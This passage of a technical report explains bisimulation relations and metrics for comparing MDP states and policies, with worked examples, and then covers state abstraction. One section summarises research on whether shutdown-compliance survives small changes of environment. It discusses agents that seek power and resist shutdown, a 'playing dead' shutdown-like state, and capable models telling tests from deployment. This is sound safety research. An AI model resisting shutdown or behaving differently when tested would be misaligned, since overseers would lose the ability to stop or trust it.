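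The merged model also gives the right value for any other policy that acts the same way in bisimilar states. It can't represent a policy that acts differently in them, such as one that works in one of two identical rooms and idles in the other. This limitation matters for comparing policies but not for finding an optimal one.

### Trajectories can be stricter or weaker than bisimulation

Whether trajectory equivalence is stricter than bisimulation depends on what the trajectories record. Castro and Panangaden studied this for states of a fully observed MDP. They fix a sequence of actions $\theta$ in advance, one for each time step, and ask how likely each trajectory is when a run starts in a given state and follows that sequence. Their first version of a trajectory lists rewards and the exact identity of each state reached. Two states are trajectory equivalent if

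$$\Pr(\alpha\mid s,\theta)=\Pr(\alpha\mid t,\theta)$$

for every action sequence $\theta$ and every finite trajectory $\alpha$.

This condition is stricter than bisimulation. Even for one-step trajectories, it requires equal rewards and equal probabilities of reaching each individual state, so the probabilities of reaching each class also match. But bisimilar states can fail the condition, as an example with four states and one action shows. From $s$ the process moves to $t$ or $t'$ with probability 0.5 each, while from $s'$ it always moves to $t'$. Every step earns a reward of 1, so all the states are bisimilar. Yet $s$ and $s'$ fail the condition because only a run from $s$ can reach $t$ on its first step.

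Castro and Panangaden consider these distinctions undesirable. Two disconnected copies of the same process would count as different merely because their states have different names. Their second version therefore replaces each state in the trajectory with its reward class, the set of states that match it in reward for every action. Bisimulation then becomes the stricter condition.

The definition implies one direction, that bisimilar states give every sequence of rewards and reward classes the same probability. Each reward class is a union of bisimulation classes, so bisimilar states enter each reward class with equal probability. All states in a bisimulation class have the same distribution over what follows, so the argument repeats for the next step.

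To show that the converse fails, Castro and Panangaden use the following process, which again has a single action.

| State | Reward | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| $s$ | 0 | $t_1$ or $t_2$, probability 0.5 each |
| $s'$ | 0 | $t'$ |
| $t_1$ | 1 | $u_1$ |
| $t_2$ | 1 | $u_2$ |
| $t'$ | 1 | $u'_1$ or $u'_2$, probability 0.5 each |
| $u_1$, $u'_1$ | 1 | itself |
| $u_2$, $u'_2$ | 2 | itself |

From either $s$ or $s'$, the rewards are 0, then 1, and then either 1 forever or 2 forever, with probability 0.5 each. We therefore cannot tell the two starting states apart using records of rewards and reward classes. But $t_1$ always leads to rewards of 1, $t_2$ always leads to rewards of 2, and $t'$ can lead to either, so no two of these three states are bisimilar. Since $s$ leads to $t_1$ or $t_2$ and $s'$ leads to $t'$, the starting states are not bisimilar either.

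The only difference is when chance settles the outcome. From $s$ the first move settles it, and from $s'$ the second.

Repeating the trajectory comparison separates states that a single comparison wrongly groups together. The first round starts with the reward classes and regroups the states, keeping two together only if they have equal rewards and give equal probability to every trajectory of rewards and classes. The next round regroups them again, using trajectories recorded with the new classes. In the example, the first round separates $t_1$, $t_2$ and $t'$ but leaves $s$ and $s'$ together. The second round separates $s$ from $s'$ because the first step from $s$ enters the class of $t_1$ half the time, while the first step from $s'$ never does.

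Castro and Panangaden prove that this process reaches a fixed point, a grouping that another round leaves unchanged, and that the fixed point is bisimulation. At a fixed point, two states in the same class have equal rewards and give equal probability to every trajectory. A one-step trajectory records which class comes next, so giving every one-step trajectory equal probability is the second condition of the definition. No fixed number of rounds is enough for every process, because larger versions of the example can delay the split by any number of rounds.

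Fixing the actions in advance is unusual in reinforcement learning, where policies react to what they observe. Castro and Panangaden chose it because it is closest to how computer scientists compare programs by their outputs, and they conjectured that reactive policies would allow a very similar analysis. The analysis extends easily to policies that react only to what the trajectory records. The probability of a record together with its actions is the probability that the policy chooses those actions, given the record so far, times $\Pr(\alpha\mid s,\theta)$ for the same actions. The first factor is the same for both starting states, so the products are equal if the second factors are. This argument fails for a policy that observes more than the trajectory records, because such a policy may act differently in states that the record does not distinguish.

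### From states to policies

An induced chain is a process with a single action, so every theorem about states in such a process applies to it. The comparison of two policies has four steps:

1. Fix each policy in the environment. The states of each induced chain are pairs $x=(s,h)$ of an environment state and an internal state.
2. Put both chains into one larger chain, with no transitions between them.
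3. Choose which features of each step are visible, and run partition refinement from the grouping they give.
4. Check whether the two starting states end up in the same class. If a policy's starting state is random, add a dummy state that leads to each possible start with the right probability.

Combining the chains in this way is standard. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) uses the same construction to define a distance between two MDPs. Blute and colleagues call having to combine the states slightly awkward, but only the notation is awkward.

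For a comparison in which observations, actions and rewards are visible, let $U(h'\mid h,a,o')$ be the probability that the policy's internal state changes from $h$ to $h'$ after action $a$ and next observation $o'$. From $x=(s,h)$ with observation $o$, the probability of taking action $a$ and landing in class $C$ is

$$T(x,a,C)=\pi(a\mid o,h)\sum_{(s',h')\in C}P(s'\mid s,a)\,U(h'\mid h,a,o').$$

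Two pairs $x$ and $y$ match if they have the same observation, give the same reward for every action the policies might take there, and have equal $T$ for every action and class. Summing $T$ over all classes gives the probability of an action, so each action is equally likely in matching pairs.

Of the two agents described earlier that choose a turn at random, one tosses a coin at the entrance of the maze and the other tosses it at the fork. At the fork, the first agent has "left" or "right" in memory and turns left with probability 1 or 0 accordingly. The second agent has a blank memory and turns left with probability 0.5. Partition refinement therefore puts these three states in separate classes. One step earlier, the first agent enters the "left" class half the time and the second agent never does, so their starting states are not bisimilar. The states $s$ and $s'$ in Castro and Panangaden's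 example differ in the same way, except that the randomness there is in the environment instead of the agent.

If the chain's states did not include $h$, each agent would have only one state at the fork and would turn left there half the time, so the comparison would show no difference between the agents.

Even when we include memory in the comparison, agents with different memories can be bisimilar. Suppose one agent counts its steps but never uses the count, and another acts the same way without counting. We can relate every pair $(s,h)$ of the first agent to the pair of the second agent with the same $s$, whatever the count is. This relation passes the test, so the agents are bisimilar.

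In an endless task, the counting agent's chain has infinitely many states. Kiefer and Tang (2020), in *Comparing Labelled Markov Decision Processes*, give this as one reason to study only memoryless policies. They note that a policy with memory generally induces an infinite chain, even in a finite environment, and that bisimulation then becomes less natural. Partition refinement cannot simply list the states of an infinite chain, but a relation written by hand, like the one for the counting agent, can still prove two policies equivalent.

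If the starting states are bisimilar, every sequence of visible labels has the same probability under both policies. When the labels are observations, actions and rewards, the policies are therefore trajectory-equivalent for runs of every length. The converse is false, since the coin-tossing agents are trajectory-equivalent but not bisimilar. Like a comparison of trajectories, a bisimulation check applies only to the environment used to build the chains.

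### The answer depends on what is visible

The visible labels determine the initial groups and therefore affect every later split. Suppose both ends of the maze give one point and look the same. The table compares three pairs of policies under different choices of labels. In every case, the chain includes the internal state.

| Visible labels | Always left and always right | Coin at the entrance and coin at the fork | Counting steps and not counting |
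|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Bisimilar | Bisimilar | Bisimilar |
| Rewards and actions | Not bisimilar | Not bisimilar | Bisimilar |
| Rewards, actions and memory contents | Not bisimilar | Not bisimilar | Not bisimilar |

If only rewards are visible, the direction of the turn doesn't matter because both ends give the same reward. The timing of the coin toss doesn't matter either, because the toss only decides between two turns that count as identical. Once actions are visible, these policies are no longer equivalent. The counting agent and its twin stop being equivalent only when the contents of memory are visible. This is similar to Wilson's definition, which requires the policies' memories to match directly.

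If nothing is visible, the relation that joins all states is a bisimulation, and any two policies count as equivalent. In a less extreme example from Blute and colleagues, a system's state is a point in the plane. One type of move shifts the point horizontally by a random amount, and another shifts it vertically. Both moves are always possible, and an observer cannot see the point's position. The system has infinitely many states, but it is bisimilar to a system with only one. If the observer could see the coordinates, no two points would be bisimilar.

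The choice of labels therefore needs a justification. Someone replacing a warehouse robot may care only about deliveries, while someone who shares a corridor with it also cares which side it passes on. Making memory contents visible is harder to justify, because two networks that store the same information in different forms would then count as different.

### Matching every action or only the policy's own

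The definition for MDPs requires states to match under every action. Castro considered this too pessimistic for many purposes, since a difference under an action that the agent never takes can keep two states apart. He introduced on-policy bisimulation, which fixes a policy $\pi$ and requires related states to have the same average reward under it,

$$\sum_a\pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)=\sum_a\pi(a\mid t)\,r(t,a),$$

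and the same probability of entering each class when actions come from $\pi$. States related in this way have equal values $V^\pi$.

Neither on-policy bisimulation nor the all-action relation implies the other, as *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (Castro, Kastner and colleagues, 2023) points out. States that match under every action can fail to match under a policy that treats them differently. For example, in two identical copies of a maze where a left turn earns one point and a right turn earns nothing, each state is bisimilar to its copy. If the agent turns left in the first copy and right in the second, the average rewards at the two forks are 1 and 0, so the forks are not on-policy bisimilar.

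This is also why all-action bisimulation cannot compare policies. It would match the two starting states whatever the agents did, because it depends only on the environment's rewards and transition probabilities. However, if a policy acts the same way in all bisimilar states, all-action bisimilarity implies on-policy bisimilarity, because the policy averages matching rewards and transition probabilities with the same weights.

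Conversely, states that the all-action relation separates can be bisimilar under a particular policy. In a version of one of Castro's examples, action $a$ earns $K$ points in state $s$ and nothing in state $t$, action $b$ earns nothing in $s$ and $K$ points in $t$, and each state always leads back to itself. The all-action relation separates the states because it compares $a$ with $a$ and $b$ with $b$. A policy that takes $a$ in $s$ and $b$ in $t$ earns $K$ at every step from either state, so the states are bisimilar under this policy. With $\gamma=0.9$, both have value $10K$. Castro notes that an earlier variant, lax bisimulation, also matches these states because it allows an action in one state to correspond to a differently named action in the other.

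Averaging can hide differences too. Suppose $a$ earns 1 and $b$ earns 0 in one state, both actions earn 0.5 in another, and every action ends the run. A policy that picks between the actions with a fair coin has an average reward of 0.5 in both states, so the two states are on-policy bisimilar. But a run from the first state earns 1 or 0, while a run from the second always earns 0.5. Castro's relation preserves the policy's value but not its trajectories, so comparing behaviour requires the stricter version with visible actions and rewards.

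Kiefer and Tang proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether some memoryless policy makes two given starting states bisimilar in a finite MDP with visible state labels. No efficient method is therefore known for all cases. Finding a policy that makes the two states not bisimilar takes polynomial time. Kiefer and Tang were partly motivated by anonymity, where equivalence means that an observer can't tell which of two processes is running.

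The all-action relation is safer while an agent is still looking for a better policy, because it separates states that differ under at least one action. An on-policy relation can stop holding as the agent learns. In the example with $K$ points, a learner that merged $s$ and $t$ under the good policy would have to use the same action probabilities in both states from then on, so it could earn at most $K/2$ per step on average across the two.

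## Bisimulation metrics: how different two policies are

In the five-state chain, two bisimilar states stopped being bisimilar when one probability changed from 0.50 to 0.51, which makes exact bisimulation unsuitable for estimated models. The same problem arises when comparing policies. If further training shifts a policy's action probabilities by a thousandth, exact bisimulation will usually classify the old and new versions as different, just as it would two unrelated policies.

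In a version of an example from Ferns and colleagues, states $s$ and $t$ each lead either to a state $u$ that never gives a reward or to a state $v$ that gives a reward of $r$ at every step. If $r$ is zero, all four states are bisimilar. If $r$ is one millionth, $v$ is not bisimilar to any of the other states, and $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar only if they have exactly the same chance of reaching $v$, even though their expected returns are nearly the same.

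Allowing a small tolerance doesn't help, because being within a tolerance isn't an equivalence relation, as with the scores within 0.05 of each other. In 1997, Thomas Dean, Robert Givan and Sonia Leach grouped states with nearly equal probabilities, but their merged model had ranges instead of single probabilities, so it was more general than an MDP. Ferns and colleagues kept the MDP and measured how far two states are from being bisimilar.

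### Building the metric

They wanted a distance that is zero exactly when two states are bisimilar. That alone is easy to get, by putting bisimilar states at distance 0 and all other pairs at distance 1, but such a distance says no more than the relation does. They therefore also required the distance to vary smoothly with the rewards and probabilities. Their metric satisfies

$$d(s,t)=\max_a\Big(|r(s,a)-r(t,a)|+\gamma\,W_d\big(P(\cdot\mid s,a),P(\cdot\mid t,a)\big)\Big).$$

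For each action, the formula adds the difference in immediate reward to the discounted Kantorovich distance between the two distributions of next states. The distance between $s$ and $t$ is the largest of these sums. The symbol $d$ is on both sides because the Kantorovich distance weights the probability moved from one next state to another by the distance between those states, which the same formula determines.

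Ferns and colleagues weight the two terms, for example by $1-\gamma$ for the reward difference and $\gamma$ for the other term, so that rewards between 0 and 1 give distances between 0 and 1. This report uses weights of 1 and $\gamma$, as in Castro's later version. This multiplies every distance by $1/(1-\gamma)$ and puts distances in the same units as returns. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, two states can be at most 10 apart.

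The Kantorovich distance in this formula is zero when two states differ only in which of two bisimilar states they lead to, because moving probability between bisimilar states adds nothing to the distance. Total variation could not replace it, because it would separate such states.

Ferns and colleagues tried a variant that uses total variation between bisimulation classes, which treats all non-bisimilar next states as equally far apart. On a grid of 25 cells, it ran 100 to 10,000 times faster than the original. They then merged cells within a chosen distance of each other and gradually raised that distance. With high discount factors, the variant went abruptly from merging no cells to merging all of them, so it was of little use for telling similar cells from dissimilar ones.

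We can now measure the effect of changing 0.50 to 0.51 in the five-state chain. A Markov chain has only one action, so we can drop the maximum from the formula. States 3 and 4 both have zero reward, and their next states are as follows.

| | State 3 | State 4 | State 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From state 3 | 0.49 | 0 | 0.51 |
| From state 4 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

To turn the first row into the second, 0.20 of the probability can stay on state 3 and 0.50 on state 5. The remaining 0.29 on state 3 and 0.01 on state 5 must move to state 4. With $\gamma=0.9$, this gives

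$$d(3,4)=0.9\,\big(0.29\,d(3,4)+0.01\,d(4,5)\big).$$

The same formula gives $d(4,5)\approx1.81$, so $d(3,4)\approx0.022$. The states are no longer bisimilar, but they are very close.

### Why repeated application converges

A formula with the unknown on both sides might have no solution, or several. To find a solution, we start with the distance $d_0$ that is zero for every pair and apply the formula repeatedly, writing $d_n$ for the result after $n$ rounds. Then $d_1$ is the largest difference in immediate reward, $d_2$ also includes differences in the next reward, and $d_n$ includes differences in the first $n$ rewards.

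*Approximate Policy Iteration with Bisimulation Metrics* (Kemertas and Jepson, 2022) gives a short proof that this process converges. Suppose two candidate distances differ by at most $\Delta$ on every pair of states. Any plan for moving probability moves a total of 1, so the average distance it moves probability differs by at most $\Delta$ between the two candidates. The two Kantorovich distances therefore differ by at most $\Delta$. The reward terms are identical, so after one round the candidates differ by at most $\gamma\Delta$.

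Each round thus shrinks any disagreement by a factor of $\gamma$. Two different solutions would stay equally far apart after a round, which is impossible, so there is only one solution. The process approaches it from any bounded starting point. With rewards between 0 and 1, the error after $n$ rounds is at most $\gamma^n/(1-\gamma)$. For $\gamma=0.9$, 66 rounds bring it below 0.01. Each round requires computing a Kantorovich distance for every pair of states and every action, which makes the method slow for large environments, although Pérez notes that polynomial-time algorithms exist for Markov chains.

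States at distance zero are bisimilar. If $d(s,t)=0$, both terms of the formula are zero for every action. The rewards are therefore equal, and one distribution of next states can be turned into the other by moving probability only between states at distance zero. So both distributions give the same probability to each group of states at distance zero from one another. This makes being at distance zero a bisimulation, so $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar.

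For the other direction, every pair of states starts at distance zero under $d_0$. Two bisimilar states have equal rewards and enter each bisimulation class with equal probability, so matching their transition distributions only requires moving probability within classes. These moves add nothing to the distance if bisimilar states were at distance zero in the previous round. Bisimilar states therefore stay at distance zero in every round and in the limit.

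### The distance bounds the difference in value

The metric is useful for reinforcement learning because the values of two states differ by at most the distance between them. The proof is easiest for a Markov chain with rewards $r(x)$. Let $V_n(x)$ be the expected discounted reward over the first $n$ steps from state $x$. When $n = 0$, all values and distances are zero, so the claim holds.

Suppose that it holds after $n$ steps, so that $|V_n(x)-V_n(y)|\le d_n(x,y)$ for every pair. Writing out one more step gives

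$$|V_{n+1}(x)-V_{n+1}(y)|\le|r(x)-r(y)|+\gamma\,\Big|\sum_z\big(P(z\mid x)-P(z\mid y)\big)V_n(z)\Big|.$$

The last sum is the gap in the expected value of $V_n$ between the two distributions of next states. In its second form, the Kantorovich distance is the largest such gap over all functions whose values differ by no more than the distance between states. By assumption, $V_n$ is one of these functions, so the gap is at most $W_{d_n}$. The right-hand side is therefore at most

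$$|r(x)-r(y)|+\gamma\,W_{d_n}\big(P(\cdot\mid x),P(\cdot\mid y)\big)=d_{n+1}(x,y).$$

The claim holds for every $n$, so taking $n\to\infty$ gives $|V(x)-V(y)|\le d(x,y)$. In the altered five-state chain, the values of states 3 and 4 are about 8.211 and 8.189. They differ by 0.022, so the bound is exact for this pair.

For an MDP, Ferns and colleagues proved the same bound for optimal values. The only extra step uses the fact that each optimal value is a maximum over actions, and two maxima cannot differ by more than the largest difference for any single action. The proof also requires the metric's discount factor to be at least as large as the one used for the values. A metric with a discount factor of 0.5 could give too little weight to late differences that matter a great deal to an agent with a discount factor of 0.9.

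Many uninformative distances satisfy this bound. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, setting the distance between any two different states to 10 satisfies it. Castro and colleagues prefer a tighter bound because a learner that relies on a loose one will treat similar states as unrelated and generalise too little.

### Two policies with value 9 and distance 9

A small distance guarantees a small difference in value, but states with equal values can be far apart. Suppose an agent starts in a hall with three doors and no reward. The rooms behind the doors give rewards of 0, 1 and 2 at every step, and the agent stays in whichever room it enters. Policy A enters the room with reward 1. Policy B tosses a fair coin to choose between the rooms with rewards 0 and 2.

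With $\gamma=0.9$, a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step has value $1/(1-0.9)=10$, and a room that gives 2 at every step has value 20. From the hall, policy A's value is $0.9\times10=9$ and policy B's is $0.9\times(0.5\times20+0.5\times0)=9$.

To get the distance, we put the two induced chains side by side. The distance between the room that pays 1 and the room that pays 2 satisfies $d=1+0.9\,d$, so it is 10. The room that pays 1 is also 10 away from the room that pays 0. All of policy A's probability is on a single room, so there is only one way to spread it over policy B's two rooms:

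$$W_d=0.5\times10+0.5\times10=10.$$

Both start states give zero reward, so the distance between them is $0+0.9\times10=9$. If we compute it iteratively from zero, the distance is 0, then 0.9, then 1.71, and it approaches 9 as the iterations include later rewards.

Castro cites a result, proved by Norm Ferns and Doina Precup in 2014, that helps explain this number. Two Markov chains can be run side by side, with their random draws paired at each step to keep their rewards as close as possible. The distance between their starting states is the smallest expected discounted total of the reward gaps. Here the pairing makes no difference, because after the first step policy A always gets 1 while policy B gets 2 or 0. The gap is therefore 1 at every step after the first, and the total is $0.9+0.81+\dots=9$. Policy B's return is 9 higher than policy A's in half of the runs and 9 lower in the other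 half, so the differences cancel in the average.

Two policies can therefore have the same expected return but behave very differently. Here, policy A earns 9 points for certain, while policy B has an even chance of earning 18 or nothing. Comparing trajectories also detects this difference, so the example gives no reason to prefer bisimulation. Policy A's trajectories contain rewards of 1, while policy B's contain rewards of 2 or 0, so the policies have no trajectories in common and the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions is 1. Comparing trajectories can't, however, distinguish the agent that tosses a coin at the entrance from the one that tosses it at the fork, because their trajectories have the same distribution.

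The two distances also respond differently to small differences in reward. If policy B's rooms gave 0.99 and 1.01 points, the bisimulation distance would fall to 0.09, because the rewards would differ by only 0.01 at every step. The total variation distance between the trajectories would still be 1. This kind of bisimulation distance measures how much a difference affects reward, so it can be very small even when an observer could spot the difference at once.

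### Castro's on-policy metric

Because the original metric takes the maximum over actions, it can place two states far apart because of an action the policy never takes. Suppose a robot can be in either of two corridors that are identical except that one has a staircase on the right, where turning right loses 100 points. The corridors are then at least 100 apart, even if the robot never turns right. Castro objected to this pessimism, although he acknowledges that it is desirable for guaranteeing safe behaviour. He reports that he and Precup found in 2010 that it gave poor results when they used the metric to transfer a policy between tasks.

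The metric also compares actions by name. In the earlier example, where action $a$ earns $K$ points in state $s$ and action $b$ earns $K$ points in state $t$, both states have an optimal value of $10K$ when $\gamma=0.9$. But the distance between them is also $10K$, because each action earns $K$ in one state and nothing in the other at every step. Increasing $K$ loosens the bound on the value difference without limit, while the true difference stays at zero. Taylor, Precup and Panangaden (2008) addressed this with a metric version of lax bisimulation. They proved that it bounds differences in optimal value more tightly than the original metric, though Castro objects that the lax metric is still pessimistic.

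His own metric removes both problems by fixing a policy $\pi$:

$$d^\pi(s,t)=|r^\pi(s)-r^\pi(t)|+\gamma\,W_{d^\pi}\big(P^\pi(\cdot\mid s),P^\pi(\cdot\mid t)\big).$$

Here $r^\pi$ is the average reward under the policy, and $P^\pi$ gives the transition probabilities of the induced chain. If the policy never turns right, the staircase no longer affects the distance between the corridors. Under the policy that takes $a$ in $s$ and $b$ in $t$, the distance between $s$ and $t$ is zero. The proof of the value bound also applies to $d^\pi$, so $|V^\pi(s)-V^\pi(t)|\le d^\pi(s,t)$.

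This metric compares two states under one policy. To compare two policies, we again put their induced chains side by side and take the distance between the starting states. The value bound then limits how much the policies' expected returns can differ. As with exact bisimulation, each chain must include any memory the policy uses, or the distance can be wrong.

Suppose the hall leads to a single room with three buttons that give 0, 1 and 2 points. Policy A always presses the button that gives 1. Policy B chooses between the other two by tossing a coin, either tossing it once and keeping the result or tossing it again at every step.

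| How policy B uses the coin | Does the chain include memory? | Distance from policy A |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses once and remembers | Yes | 9 |
| Tosses once and remembers | No | 0 |
| Tosses at every step | Makes no difference | 0 |

When policy B remembers its toss, the chain that includes this memory has one state where B always earns 2 and another where B always earns 0, just as it had two rooms before. If we leave out the memory, these states merge into one with an average reward of 1, the same as policy A's.

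The result in the last row has a different cause. A policy that tosses the coin at every step has an average reward of 1 whenever it is in the room, and the metric, like Castro's on-policy relation, compares only averages. To detect the difference, we could apply the Kantorovich distance to the joint distribution of action, reward and next state, and add a fixed penalty wherever two actions differ. This metric would be zero only for policies that match in visible actions and rewards as well as in value.

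### What happens to the metric when the policy changes

Learning changes the policy, and every change of policy also changes the on-policy metric. Kemertas and Jepson studied a learner that alternates between improving its policy and updating its estimate of the metric. Such a learner can save work by starting from its previous estimate, provided that the metric hasn't moved far. They proved that, for rewards between 0 and 1 and the weights used here,

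$$\max_{s,t}\big|d^\pi(s,t)-d^{\pi'}(s,t)\big|\le\frac{2\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest total variation distance, in any state, between the action probabilities of $\pi$ and $\pi'$.

To derive this, let $\Delta$ be the largest change in the distance between any two states. Changing the policy moves each state's average reward by at most $\epsilon$, so the difference in reward between two states changes by at most $2\epsilon$. Each state's distribution over next states also changes by at most $\epsilon$ in total variation. No distance exceeds $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the changes in the two distributions alter the Kantorovich distance by at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The change in the metric itself adds at most $\Delta$. Together,

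$$\Delta\le2\epsilon+\gamma\Big(\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}+\Delta\Big),$$

and solving for $\Delta$ gives the bound.

With $\gamma=0.9$ the bound is $200\epsilon$. If no action probability distribution changes by more than 0.01, no distance between states changes by more than 2. Once $\epsilon$ reaches 0.05, the bound is at least 10, the largest possible distance, so it gives no information.

Kemertas and Jepson tested the idea on environments with 200 states that fall into 20 groups of equivalent states. At each stage, each learner moved its policy part or all of the way towards an improved one. Smaller steps made progress slower but steadier and gave a better estimate of the metric. All the learners that took partial steps ended up with the 20 correct groups, while the one that replaced its policy outright at each stage kept changing its grouping.

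The left-hand side of the bound measures how much the distances between states change when the policy changes, not how far apart the two policies are. Consider an environment with one state and two buttons, where the first button gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. One policy always presses the first button and the other always presses the second. A state is always at distance zero from itself, so $d^\pi$ and $d^{\pi'}$ are identical and the left-hand side is zero. Yet with $\gamma=0.9$ the first policy has value 10 and the second has value 0. If we instead run each policy in its own copy of the environment, the distance between the two starting states is 10.

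Similar reasoning does bound the distance between policies. Let $D$ be the largest distance between a state in the first copy, where $\pi$ acts, and the same state in the second copy, where $\pi'$ acts. The average rewards differ by at most $\epsilon$. To compare the next states, we can move all the probability across to the matching states in the second copy, at a cost of at most $D$, and then correct for the change of policy, at a cost of at most $\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. So

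$$D\le\epsilon+\gamma\Big(D+\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma}\Big),\qquad\text{which gives}\qquad D\le\frac{\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

For $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, memoryless policies are then at most 1 apart, and their expected returns differ by at most 1 point.

### Does a safety property survive a small change of environment?

The same kind of distance can compare environments. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) asked whether an agent that lets people shut it down in one environment will also do so in a similar one. Developers test agents in one setting and deploy them in another, so they need an answer before they can rely on the tests. The paper focuses on shutdown because an agent that seeks power has a reason to avoid it, and because people who notice an agent misbehaving can stop it if it doesn't resist.

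Gunter and colleagues mark some states as safe, such as those where the agent has switched itself off, and assume the agent cannot leave them. They use the formula of Ferns and colleagues to measure the distance between a state of one MDP and a state of another, taking each state's rewards and transition probabilities from its own MDP. Two MDPs are within $\delta$ of each other if every state in each MDP is within $\delta$ of some state in the other.

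In this part of their work, they do not know the agent's exact policy and assume only that it is nearly optimal, meaning that its value from every state is less than $\varepsilon$ below the optimal value. An MDP is $(N,\varepsilon)$-safe if every such policy reaches a safe state within $N$ steps on average from any starting state. The pessimism that Castro wanted to avoid is useful here because a distance that covers every action applies whatever policy the agent has. The framework also covers agents that remember or keep learning, since the state can include the agent's memory.

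Their theorem states that if an MDP is $(N,\varepsilon)$-safe, there is some $\delta$ such that every MDP within $\delta$ of it is $(N+1,\varepsilon/2)$-safe, provided that in the new MDP no other state is within $\sqrt\delta$ of a safe one. If $\delta$ is small enough, the new step count and margin can be as close to $N$ and $\varepsilon$ as one likes.

An example called "playing dead" shows why the proviso is essential. It adds a state that closely resembles shutdown, except that one action there earns a tiny reward and has a tiny chance of returning the agent to normal operation. Every move that used to lead to shutdown now leads to this state. The new MDP can be as close to the old one as we like, but no policy, nearly optimal or otherwise, can reach a safe state, because the construction has removed every route to shutdown. The example therefore shows that two MDPs can be very close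 even when only one of them allows shutdown, but it is weaker evidence about what agents would choose to do.

Discounting explains why the false shutdown state is so close to the real one. Suppose the reward and the chance of escape are both 0.001. With $\gamma=0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the two states are at most about 0.1 apart on a scale from 0 to 10. An agent that keeps trying to escape takes 1,000 steps on average to succeed, and by then the discount has made any later difference negligible. But whether an agent ever shuts down isn't a discounted quantity, so a distance built to bound discounted returns can be small even when two states differ in this respect.

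Gunter and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The permitted change $\delta$ may be too small to cover any realistic difference between testing and deployment. An agent can also count as safe if it resists shutdown for a while and gives in later, perhaps after doing harm. Finally, giving every action a one-in-$N$ chance of leading to shutdown makes an MDP safe by this definition, but when $N$ is large, this change is tiny and hardly makes the agent less dangerous.

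For language models, whose policies are fixed and need not be nearly optimal, they used a different distance, partly because the bisimulation metric would require too much computation over so many states. This distance combines changes in transition probabilities with changes in embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a network represents its inputs. They proved a limit on how fast the probability of eventual shutdown can fall as this distance grows, but the limit holds only for small enough changes. They also expect the approach to become harder to apply as models improve, because more capable models are better at telling tests from real use, and their embeddings of the two will be further apart.

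## Value-consistent state abstraction: keeping only what matters for the task

A bisimulation metric can put two policies far apart even when their expected returns are equal, as it did with the two policies of value 9. This is a fault for anyone who cares only about expected return. For example, a robot that sorts parcels may see the colour of the wall behind them. If the colour counts as visible, bisimulation separates any two states whose walls differ in colour, even if the colour never affects the score and the robot can ignore it. Value-consistent state abstraction instead merges states whose values are equal or nearly equal, including the starting states of those two policies.

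A state abstraction is a function $\phi$ that maps each state $s$ to a merged state $\phi(s)$. An agent that sees only $\phi(s)$ must use the same action probabilities in all the states that $\phi$ merges, but it has fewer states to deal with. This matters because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of objects a robot handles.

### Five levels of merging

In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman sorted earlier abstraction methods into five types. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, summarises what each type guarantees for planning and for the Q-learning algorithm. After each step, Q-learning moves its estimate of an action's value towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

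| What merged states must share | Is the best plan for the merged model optimal in the original? | Q-learning on merged states |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and probabilities of entering each class (bisimulation) | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Action values under every policy | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Optimal action values | Yes | Converges to an optimal policy |
| A best action and its value | Yes | May not converge, but the action it rates highest is optimal |
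| A best action | Not always | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

Each row allows every merger that the row above allows, and sometimes more.

Merging states whose action values match under every policy does not preserve the one-step model. Suppose one state gives a reward of 0.9 and ends the run, while another gives no reward and leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 and ends the run. With $\gamma=0.9$, both have value 0.9 whatever the agent does, so they merge. If they have equal weight, the merged model predicts an immediate reward of 0.45, which is wrong for both, but it still gives the right value. The merger also depends on the discount factor: with $\gamma=0.5$, the values would be 0.9 and 0.5, so the states would not merge.

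Merging states with the same optimal action values can make the model inaccurate for policies that make mistakes. Suppose a door in one hall leads to a room where one button gives a reward of 1 and the other gives 0, while a door in a second hall leads to a room where both buttons give a reward of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, opening either door is worth 0.9 to an agent that then presses the best button, so the halls merge. A policy that opens the door but always presses the bad button in the first room has value 0 in the first hall and 0.9 in the second, but a merged model that weights the halls equally gives 0.45 for both.

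When merged states need to share only a best action and its value, the model can also be wrong about the other actions. Suppose turning left earns 1 point in two merged states, while turning right earns 0 in one and 0.8 in the other. The estimate for turning right is an average that depends on how often the learner tries it in each state. The estimate will settle if the learner's behaviour stays fixed, but it may never settle if the learner keeps changing how it explores. Either way, it remains at or below 0.8, so the learner still prefers left.

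Merging states just because they share a best action can lead to a suboptimal policy. Suppose that turning left at a junction leads to a room where pressing a button earns 1 point, while turning right gives 0.1 at once and leads to a room where the button earns 0.5. Pressing the button is best in both rooms, so they merge. Both turns now seem to lead to the same place, and the extra 0.1 makes right look better. With a discount factor of 0.9, left is worth 0.9 and right is worth $0.1+0.9\times0.5=0.55$. More data wouldn't help, because the learner has a single estimate for both rooms. Walsh and colleagues note that policy search may still work. It can evaluate whole policies in the real environment, and the merged states can represent the best one.

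In a small grid task from the same paper, the state consists of coordinates $X$ and $Y$, a colour and a counter. One action changes the colour, with a penalty that depends on the current colour, and another advances the counter, with a fixed penalty. With 100 colours and 100 counter values, there are 10,000 states for each position. Merging states with the same optimal action values removes the counter and leaves 100 states per position. Merging states with the same best action and the same value for that action also removes the colour, because changing it is never worthwhile, and leaves one state per position. Merging states with the same best action, regardless of its value, removes even $Y$, and planning with $X$ alone gives a suboptimal policy.

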